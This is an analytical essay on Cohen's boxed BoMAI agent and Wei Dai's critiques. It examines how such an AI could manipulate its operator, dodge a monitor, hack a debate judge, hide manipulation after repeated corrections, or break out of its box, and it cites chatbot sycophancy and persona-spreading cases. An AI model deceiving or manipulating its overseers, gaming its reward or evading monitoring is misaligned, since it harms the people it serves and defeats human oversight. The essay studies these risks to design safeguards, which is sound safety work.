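People repeat the versions of an idea they find most compelling, so it can become better at spreading even though the agent doesn't optimise it for that. This weakens Cohen's argument, but the same process affects every idea people pass on, and very few have done damage on the scale Dai feared.

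### World-models with aims of their own

Cohen's principle also assumes that nothing inside the system is trying to affect the outside world. Dai won the largest prize, $120, for describing how something inside it might be trying to do so.

BoMAI favours world-models that predict well, however they work. One such model might simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might work out that somebody is using their output as predictions. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, and then forecast a high reward for some text that would hack the operator's mind and serve their own purposes in our world. BoMAI would print the text because it seemed the best way to earn reward.

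Cohen took this seriously, though it sounds far-fetched. He first answered that the beings must be running some prediction method, and that a program running only that method would be faster. The 2019 version of BoMAI penalised slow programs, so the program without the beings should win. Dai replied that a program that sets up the beings could be much shorter than the method they would eventually invent, and BoMAI also favoured short programs. In a related exchange with Paul Christiano, Cohen put the chance that programs of this kind would dominate at perhaps one in five, which he conceded was very high.

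Christiano noted that the theorem allows the beings to cause trouble any finite number of times. Each time, they have to make a prediction that differs from the true model's, and their program loses probability, so the trouble eventually stops. Dai observed that a single such episode could be a disaster.

The current version of BoMAI penalises memory instead of time, which should make such programs less likely, because beings who choose texts for their effects outside would need memory to represent the outside world. But the beings might plan between episodes, when memory isn't penalised, and keep only a short list of the texts they want BoMAI to print. Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption would have to exclude this too, and it isn't obvious that it does.

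### Trying again after a manipulation

Cohen expected designers to deal with manipulation by noticing it, changing the design and running the agent again. Dai thought this would make a catastrophic side effect more likely than if designers stopped and switched to an entirely different design when they discovered that the agent had hacked an operator's mind. Under Cohen's approach, they would block that form of hacking and try again, repeating this until they got a useful answer.

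Dai gave no figures, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose the agent could use 100 forms of manipulation, all equally likely, and two of them are catastrophic. Designers who stop after the first form run a 2% risk. If they block each form and go on to another until they have met $t$ different ones, the chance that at least one was catastrophic is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{98}{t}}{\binom{100}{t}} = 1 - \frac{(100-t)(99-t)}{100 \times 99}$$

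| Forms of manipulation met | Risk of a catastrophic one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 75% |

This is a little unfair to the second plan, because some changes will work. Let $q$ be the chance that any one manipulation is catastrophic, and $s$ the chance that a change to the design makes honest work the agent's best option, so that the retries can end. If these chances stay the same throughout, the total risk is

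$$\frac{q}{q + s - qs}$$

With $q$ at 2%, the risk is about 4% if half of the changes work and 17% if one in ten does. The first plan also has some risk, since the entirely different design might manipulate people too.

Cohen replied that Dai's argument didn't seem right to him, and pointed again to a second operator who watches the first and can end the episode. He also said that hacking someone's mind for reward, or even winning their devotion, still didn't seem very dangerous to humanity, because nothing would be optimising for a catastrophe. In effect, he was disputing the example's figure of two catastrophic forms in 100. Ten tries multiply a small risk by about ten. If only two forms in 100 million are catastrophic, ten tries bring the risk to one in five million, which most people would accept for a cancer cure. Cohen and Dai therefore disagreed about a proportion that neither of them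 could estimate.

The calculation also assumes that designers notice every manipulation. Suppose they would notice only 80 of the 100 forms, and that both catastrophic ones are among the 20 they would miss. This is plausible, because people have no reason to complain about a world view that feels like insight. The designers block one noticeable form after another and stop when the sessions look fine. If none of their changes makes the agent honest, they will end up with one of the 20 hidden forms, which has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. They would also keep using the agent, believing they had fixed it.

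*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar process with an imaginary AI called Alex. Developers catch some of Alex's misbehaviour and train against it, which selects for an Alex that is better at avoiding misbehaviour they can detect. They continue because they want useful work from it, and eventually they see no misbehaviour. Alex later seizes permanent control. BoMAI shouldn't have that ambition, but repeated corrections could select for hidden manipulation in the same way.

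### Making the operator forget

An early draft of BoMAI would have prevented some operators from carrying memories out of the room. In an antechamber between the room and the outside world, a random action would have determined whether the departing operator received a drug to cause retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the dose.

The designers included this step for the proof. They had to deal with the world-model described earlier, in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, because ordinary experience can't refute it. The draft penalised slow programs, so they needed the memory-based program to be slower than the true one.

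Random amnesia was a way to waste the memory-based program's time. To predict the reward, the program has to simulate what happens outside after the operator leaves, which depends on whether the operator remembers the session. It can simulate a future in which the operator remembers when in fact the operator forgets. The true program doesn't need the outside world to predict the reward, so it can wait until the outcome is known and simulate only that. The draft's Useless Computation Assumption was roughly that at least some of the work of simulating the wrong future is wasted. A lemma then showed that, with a harsh enough time penalty, BoMAI would eventually reject the simple memory-based program.

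Joe Collman, a commenter, objected that simulating what operators do after they leave might not be wasted effort, because it could teach the program about their minds and so help it predict their scores. Cohen replied that the extra simulation only had to be less than perfectly useful. Christiano doubted that the theorem needed the memory trick, and thought other things similar to memory could cause the same problem. Asked about a set-up without the amnesia, Cohen wrote that "it might still be benign, but I don't know how to show it".

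Cohen and colleagues had hoped to avoid the step, and the version published in 2020 omits it. Its memory penalty works against such programs directly, so no one has to forget anything to slow them down.

The amnesia would have wasted sessions, because an operator who forgets a session can't use its answer. If the random action triggered the drug half the time, the designers would need two sessions on average for each one an operator remembered. A transcript could save the answer, but then less would depend on the operator's memory, and the proof relied on that dependence.

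Erasing the operator's memory would also have been bad for the operator. Common sedatives such as midazolam mainly stop people from forming new memories and don't reliably erase the previous few hours, so the designers would have needed a drug that doesn't exist or something much harsher. The operator couldn't report a threat they had forgotten, and nobody could usefully debrief them. The feelings might remain anyway, so an operator could go home frightened without knowing why. In 2010, Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with severe amnesia, and the patients' emotions outlasted their memory of the films.

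Forgetting would have had one advantage, since operators can't spread a world view they don't remember. The draft separately raised the idea of offering amnesia to operators who wanted it. This is much easier to defend than giving it at random, but operators who value their new world view are unlikely to ask for it.

### What chatbots have left behind in people

Nobody has studied people after they left a room like BoMAI's, but researchers have some evidence of what stays with people after they talk to chatbots. The evidence is strongest for beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 Turbo had short conversations with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

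This was a large randomised experiment, so it is strong evidence that one conversation can change a belief for months. However, the model is now obsolete, and almost everything it told people was true. The change also lasted better than the shifts in political opinion described earlier, most of which faded within months. Perhaps a specific belief that has lost its supporting facts recovers more slowly than a general attitude does.

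In 2026, Costello and other colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. When GPT-4o argued for a theory that people were unsure about, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one. People also rated GPT-4o more highly when it argued for the theory. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. These experiments are strong evidence too. The result is encouraging for an operator if somebody knows which belief to correct.

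GPT-4o itself is the best-known case of dependence and devotion. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users campaigned to get it back, many of them describing the loss of a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Users protested again when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and said the training for that update had used users' thumbs-up ratings. A model trained partly on approval therefore gained defenders, apparently without anyone intending it, which fits Cohen's guess about devoted operators.

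The campaigns certainly happened and changed a company's plans, but they are weak evidence of the model's influence over people. Some users preferred its writing, and customers can campaign for a product that has no ability to persuade them, as Coca-Cola's did in 1985 when they forced the return of the old recipe.

Studies of lost autonomy provide closer evidence of harm done through the user. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of Claude conversations discussed earlier, found that some people had apparently sent partners or relatives personal messages written entirely by Claude, and some regretted it. Users gave lower ratings than usual to conversations in which they seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or scripts, but those who seemed to have acted on a false belief kept giving high ratings. The sample was very large, but the researchers had to infer from the text what people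 did and couldn't tell what they would have done otherwise, so the evidence is moderately strong. If operators are similar, designers can't rely on regret to identify those who left with a false belief.

Experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025 give better evidence about cause. People discussed a quarrel with an AI, and when it took their side, they became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The other person in the quarrel is also worse off, despite never having talked to the AI. The researchers measured people's intentions but didn't track how the quarrels ended.

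The evidence on ideas that spread is the weakest, but it is the closest to what Dai described. In her September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez collected public posts by people whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona. Many users came to see themselves as the persona's partner. They published its messages, set up online communities for it and argued for its rights. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats. Lopez thought all of this could happen without the models planning it.

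If her account is right, an AI's words can lead people to copy them without the AI planning it, which is more than we would expect from Cohen's default. But her cases come from people who chose to post, some of whom may have been playing a role, and we can't tell how common such cases are among hundreds of millions of users. The seeds also worked because other people could open the same model at home, which nobody could do with BoMAI. Nobody has measured how many new believers each believer makes, so we don't know whether $R$ was ever above 1.

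## Changes to the room that protect the operator

Designers should first check whether the task needs an operator in the room, since without one the agent has nobody there to manipulate. If the task does need an operator, designers can give the agent less time and fewer words, bring in more people or a second agent, or change what the agent is scored on.

### Leaving the operator out

Cohen and colleagues allow a program to give the rewards for simple tasks. A proof checker is another good candidate, along with the protein-making equipment described earlier, because it verifies every step of a mathematical proof regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds. When a machine replaces the operator, BoMAI has nobody to deceive, frighten or keep from leaving.

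A person still reads the output afterwards, but that reader is safer than an operator would be. BoMAI chooses the text to get a high score from a machine, so flattering the reader would not raise its score.

The main drawback is that nobody knows how to write a program that scores research plans. Designers could have a language model score them instead, but a model trained on human judgments would probably overrate confident prose, as people do, and BoMAI would still have a reason to exploit that. Fooling the model harms nobody in the room, but whoever relies on the plan still gets a bad one.

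Software can also fail in ways that people don't. If a string of text crashes the scoring program or overwrites its memory, BoMAI might use that string to set its own reward or run code on the room's computer. Mathematically verifying the scoring program would help, and this is much easier to do for a small proof checker than for a laboratory.

### Shorter episodes and fewer words

When the task needs a person, designers can limit how long the agent has to influence them. In the earlier ten-step example, the manipulative policy earns 0.75 at each of the first two steps while it wins the operator's loyalty, then 1.0 at every step after that. The convincing wrong answer earns 0.85 throughout. In an episode of $m$ timesteps, manipulation earns more when

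$$2(0.75) + 1.0\,(m-2) > 0.85\,m, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad m > 3.3$$

With three timesteps or fewer, the episode ends before the loyalty has repaid the effort of winning it. The agent then gives the convincing wrong answer, so short episodes protect the operator from slow manipulation without making the agent honest. (The single-reward rule discussed earlier would undo this benefit.)

An operator could still use BoMAI for a long project by splitting an afternoon's work into many short episodes, because BoMAI remembers earlier sessions. The agent would gain nothing in one episode by preparing for the next, so the operator would have to score each step partly by how useful it looked for later steps, as in the MONA training method. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the aim is for AI systems to pursue only strategies that humans can understand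 and oversee. Under this scoring, BoMAI would drop any good plan whose first step looked pointless to the operator.

Influence could still build up by accident. If one episode leaves the operator charmed, BoMAI can exploit that in the next one even though it didn't plan ahead. Changing operators between episodes would reduce this risk, but each new operator would need time to learn the problem.

Designers can also limit the text. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* points out that every channel between researchers and a boxed AI is useful to both sides: the researchers use it to study the AI, and the AI can use it to manipulate them. BoMAI's design has already cut the channels to one, so the remaining choice is how narrow to make it. If the agent can choose among $k$ messages at each of $m$ timesteps, its output carries at most

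$$m \log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

Twenty yes-or-no answers carry 20 bits, while twenty 500-character strings drawn from a 64-symbol alphabet could carry 60,000. An agent probably couldn't persuade anyone to adopt a new world view with 20 bits, especially if the designers wrote both possible messages.

An AI limited to short answers could still lie, for example by giving a false "no" to an operator with worrying symptoms. A bare answer also gives the operator no reasoning to examine, so they are less able to spot a mistake. Strict limits on text therefore suit problems whose answers are short and easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. They would make BoMAI nearly useless for research plans.

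### A monitor who cannot read the screen

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suggested dividing the room in half. The operator would talk to BoMAI in one half. A monitor in the other half would watch the operator for signs of hypnosis or any attempt to communicate, and would end the episode immediately on seeing either. In one comment the monitor has no other power, but in another the monitor can set all of the episode's rewards to 0.

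Letting the monitor cancel all of the agent's rewards deters manipulation much more than only letting the monitor end the episode. In the ten-step example, the agent earns 9.5 from undisturbed manipulation and 8.5 from the convincing wrong answer. If a monitor who notices the manipulation halfway through can only end the episode, the agent keeps the 4.5 it has already earned, so manipulation stops being worthwhile only when the monitor notices it more than 20% of the time. If the monitor can cancel everything, that threshold falls to 11%. The monitor has to cancel the rewards before the door opens, because otherwise an event outside the room could affect them.

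The monitor must not read the agent's text, because the monitor's decisions now affect the reward too. Otherwise, BoMAI would look for text that persuaded both people. This is perhaps not much harder than persuading one, since an argument that persuades one intelligent person often persuades another. The agent has far fewer ways to influence a monitor who sees only the operator, though it could still persuade the operator to sit still and look calm.

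The proposal's biggest weakness is that the monitor can see tears or a trance but not a false belief. An operator who has just adopted the generous world view that Wei Dai described might just look cheerful. BoMAI would also learn from each cancelled episode what monitors notice. If designers respond by making small changes and trying again, they face the growing risk calculated in the previous section.

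Watching someone type for hours is also dull. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for rare double jumps of its hand, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. A BoMAI monitor would have to look for something far less obvious.

False alarms also do harm. If the monitor cancels the rewards because an honest answer made an operator cry, perhaps by reminding them of a disease that killed a relative, BoMAI learns to avoid honest answers that upset people.

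The monitor could perform many of the duties of a safety attendant, a role the published design lacks. They would notice within seconds if the operator collapsed, so help wouldn't have to wait for the time limit. Because communication is banned, the monitor would also end the episode if the operator waved for help, without having to decide whether the agent had persuaded them to wave. The monitor would need first-aid training and a way through the partition, since the outer doors take time to open.

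A monitor would also give the agent less reason to lie to an operator with chest pains to make them stay, because the agent gains from the lie only if the monitor fails to notice the pains. But if the monitor cancels every reward when an operator looks ill, BoMAI has a stronger reason to persuade sick operators to hide their symptoms. A separate medical button that let the agent keep the rewards already given would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the agent would still lose the rewards it had yet to collect.

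The arrangement puts a second person inside a structure full of explosives. The two would also share the air, so in the larger of the two boxes considered earlier, carbon dioxide would reach 0.5% in less than four hours instead of nearly eight.

### Teams and return visits

Dai mentioned that several people could go in and evaluate an answer together. The operator would at least no longer be alone, and a colleague could question a claim as soon as it appeared on the screen. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a false answer, a majority accepts it 22% of the time. With five people, this falls to 16%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since they would all read the same text and influence each other. Each extra person might also carry a persuasive bad idea out of the room.

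Teams could also return to the room after discovering a fault in a proposal, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. This works well when an experiment outside the room reveals the fault, because the team then has evidence not chosen by BoMAI.

It works much less well when the agent's arguments are all they have to go on. The team then faces the exponentially large tree of arguments that Dai objected to searching by hand. If every claim has $b$ plausible objections and the argument goes $d$ levels deep, the number of objections to hear is

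$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

With five objections to each claim and four levels, there are 780 objections. At one objection per episode and 250 episodes a year, a team would need more than three years for one proposal. If the proposal turned out to be bad, the team would have to start again with another.

A good critic would go straight to the weakest point instead of examining every branch, and one who always did so could settle the matter in four steps. Dai pointed out that this was the purpose of AI debate, in which AI systems search for the strongest objections so that the human judge doesn't have to.

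### Two agents and one judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In the version that Cohen and colleagues adapted for the sealed room, an operator asks a yes-or-no question, two agents argue about it by text, and the operator decides the answer. One agent earns reward if the answer is yes and the other if it is no. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

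Under the last rule, both agents lose if the operator leaves early, so neither gains by driving the operator out. Cohen had earlier considered giving the second agent a reward of one minus the first agent's. If an early exit gave the first agent 0, the second would then get 1, which would give it a strong incentive to make the operator leave.

Debate is meant to prevent convincing falsehoods. In the original design, the operator has only their own judgment to guard against an agent's persuasive lies. In a debate, an equally capable opponent earns reward by exposing them. Cohen thought an opponent might also make the operator less likely to become devoted to either agent.

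But the opponent provides no such check on the operator's safety. The rule that stops the debaters from driving the operator out also gives both of them a reason to keep the operator in the room. If an operator with chest pains asks whether to leave, both debaters lose by saying yes, so neither has a reason to correct the other's "no".

Dai raised a different problem. If agent A is losing, it can claim that agent B is trying to hack the judge's mind, and that the judge will be under B's control if they read another word. The judge can't check this with B without taking that risk. If A is lying and the judge believes it, the judge stops listening to the honest side.

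Cohen suggested that if debater A ever asks the judge to stop reading debater B's messages, the judge should do so and flip coins to give A a 25% chance of winning. This makes the request a poor choice for a debater who expects to win more than 25% of the time.

Dai replied that the rule rewards real hacking. If B tries to hack the judge and A catches it, B still wins 75% of the time. Let $a$ be the accuser's chance of winning under the rule and $s$ the chance that a hacking attempt succeeds. If every failed attempt ends in an accusation, the hacker wins with probability

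$$s + (1-s)(1-a)$$

With $a$ at 25%, a debater whose honest case would win 30% of the time can raise its chances to 85% with an attack that works only 40% of the time. Changing the figure doesn't solve the problem:

| Accuser's chance of winning | A false accusation pays if the accuser's chance was below | A hacker who is caught still wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
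| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lower figure discourages false accusations but makes hacking safer, and a higher one does the reverse. The judge can't tell the two cases apart, so the same figure has to apply to both. Dai thought the result might be a race to hack the judge first.

Cohen then suggested that the judge should usually insist that A refute what B wrote instead of asking for silence. His suggestion depends on what he took to be the main assumption behind debate, that mystifying a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do it. Dai compared the judge to software with a security hole, arguing that if one message is enough to take control, the other side never gets to reply. He found no argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen said he didn't have much to add.

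Experiments with human judges have tested the milder part of this assumption, that honest arguments tend to beat dishonest ones. The earliest results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people written arguments for rival answers to hard reading questions. Reading the arguments didn't make people's answers more accurate, even when a second round added rebuttals.

Later experiments used longer, interactive debates. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. Making the models more persuasive made the judges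 more accurate. In a 2025 experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

This is good evidence that debate helps people spot false answers. However, judges in the reading experiments could see verified quotations from the hidden story, whereas BoMAI's operator may be asking about a treatment that nobody has tried. Debate may also do worse on harder questions. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that its opponent couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. The experiments also didn't test Dai's fear, because none of the debaters could take over a judge's mind with a message.

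### Scoring the operator's predictions

Instead of adding an opponent, designers could stop rewarding the agent for pleasing the operator. In the "enlightening" variant described earlier, the agent's score depends on how accurately the operator predicts an event after the conversation. If the operator types a credence of 0.9, the score is

$$\log 0.9 = -0.11 \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log 0.1 = -2.30 \text{ if it does not}$$

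The agent's penalty for confidence in something false is about 22 times its penalty for the same confidence in something true. This strongly deters the confident, tidy and mistaken answer that earned 8.5 in the ten-step example.

It does not deter the agent from manipulating someone into a belief that is probably true. Suppose BoMAI thinks an event is 90% likely. A careful explanation of the evidence would bring a cautious operator's estimate to 70%, but the agent could raise it further by also winning their trust.

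| What the agent does | Operator's credence | Agent's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the evidence | 0.70 | −0.44 |
| Explains it and wins the operator's trust by flattery | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Flatters the operator and exaggerates the evidence | 0.99 | −0.47 |

BoMAI chooses the second policy. It exaggerates less than an agent rewarded only for a high rating, but nothing in its reward favors explanation over flattery. It would earn the most from an operator who types whatever number it suggests. That operator would predict well without understanding anything, and might leave the room trusting the agent about everything else too.

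Designers can make this kind of dictation harder. The operator doesn't see the event until the conversation is over, so BoMAI has to guess it. If the designers pick the event from a wide range, BoMAI may do better by teaching the operator something general. But too wide a range brings back the irrelevant answers Cohen expected from his original scheme.

This variant would also change how much the agent gains by keeping the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues don't specify what the agent scores if the operator leaves without typing a credence. If the software filled in 0.5, the agent would score −0.69, so in the example an early exit would lower its score by about 0.4. The agent would still have a reason to delay the operator, but unlike in the main design, its loss from an early exit would not grow with the number of timesteps remaining.

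The variant still needs the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues note that without it, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction. The variant also needs a supply of events whose outcomes people can eventually record. For questions about long-term effects, those outcomes would be slow to collect.

### The safety valve

Most of these changes make it harder for BoMAI to get reward by manipulating the operator. The commenter who raised the wireheading objection described earlier thought this could make the design more dangerous, because an agent that can easily get reward by manipulating the operator won't try to break the box.

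The ten-step example can show how much this matters. Let $V$ be the most the agent can earn through the operator, honestly or otherwise, and $e$ the chance that it could break out and seize the full reward of 10. If a failed attempt earns it nothing, the agent tries to break out when

$$10\,e > V$$

| Operator | Most the agent can earn through the operator | Chance of success needed to try a breakout |
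| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to manipulate | 9.5 | 95% |
| Resists manipulation, rewards honest work | 6.0 | 60% |
| Resists manipulation, rewards almost nothing | 1.0 | 10% |

The argument is strongest against a suspicious operator who can't be pleased. It is weaker against an expert who resists flattery but gives good work high marks, because the agent can still earn a lot from them. A nearly perfect box also weakens the argument, but only if the agent forfeits its other rewards by attempting a breakout. In that case, with a one-in-a-million chance of success, even the operator who gives almost nothing would be a better prospect than a breakout. If the agent could attack the box while working honestly, any total below 10 would give it a reason to try.

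The valve is unreliable in any case. The commenter acknowledged that an agent that can get full marks with 99.98% certainty by manipulating the operator still prefers a plan that is 99.99% certain. Designers are also unlikely to leave the valve open, because an agent that manipulates its operator all day does no useful work. They would probably shut the agent down and build one whose operator was harder to manipulate.

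Designers could instead give BoMAI a source of reward that doesn't involve the operator's mind. Suppose it could print a command that ended the episode and gave it a fixed reward of 0.8 for each remaining timestep. Nothing outside the room could change that number, so the main safety argument would still hold. The agent would have no reason to attempt a breakout with less than an 80% chance of success. But it would also print the command whenever its best alternative was honest work that earned less than 0.8 per step, so the operator would get no answer to the hardest questions. It would still choose manipulation worth 9.5 over the command.

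Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a related approach for models that learn to exploit their reward during training. Developers would try to steer such a model towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking that they could easily satisfy. The main benefit would be to make worse motives, such as long-term power-seeking, less likely to develop. BoMAI's motive is fixed by definition, so only the idea of easily satisfying it applies to the sealed room.

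The commenter thought the valve accounted for nearly all of BoMAI's safety, and suggested that the agent could explore by itself as long as the valve stayed open. Cohen replied that an agent choosing its own experiments would eventually try every computable policy until it died, including the policies of other dangerous agents. He also said that BoMAI's safety depends on a secure box and not on an easily manipulated operator.

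They disagreed about how sure anyone could be that the box was secure. The commenter argued that a proof of security holds only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than its designers. Cohen answered that designers can still judge the chance that a person and a computer with limited energy could send information out by some unknown means, and he thought it very small. If he is right, $e$ is practically zero and designers can make the operator as hard to manipulate as they like.
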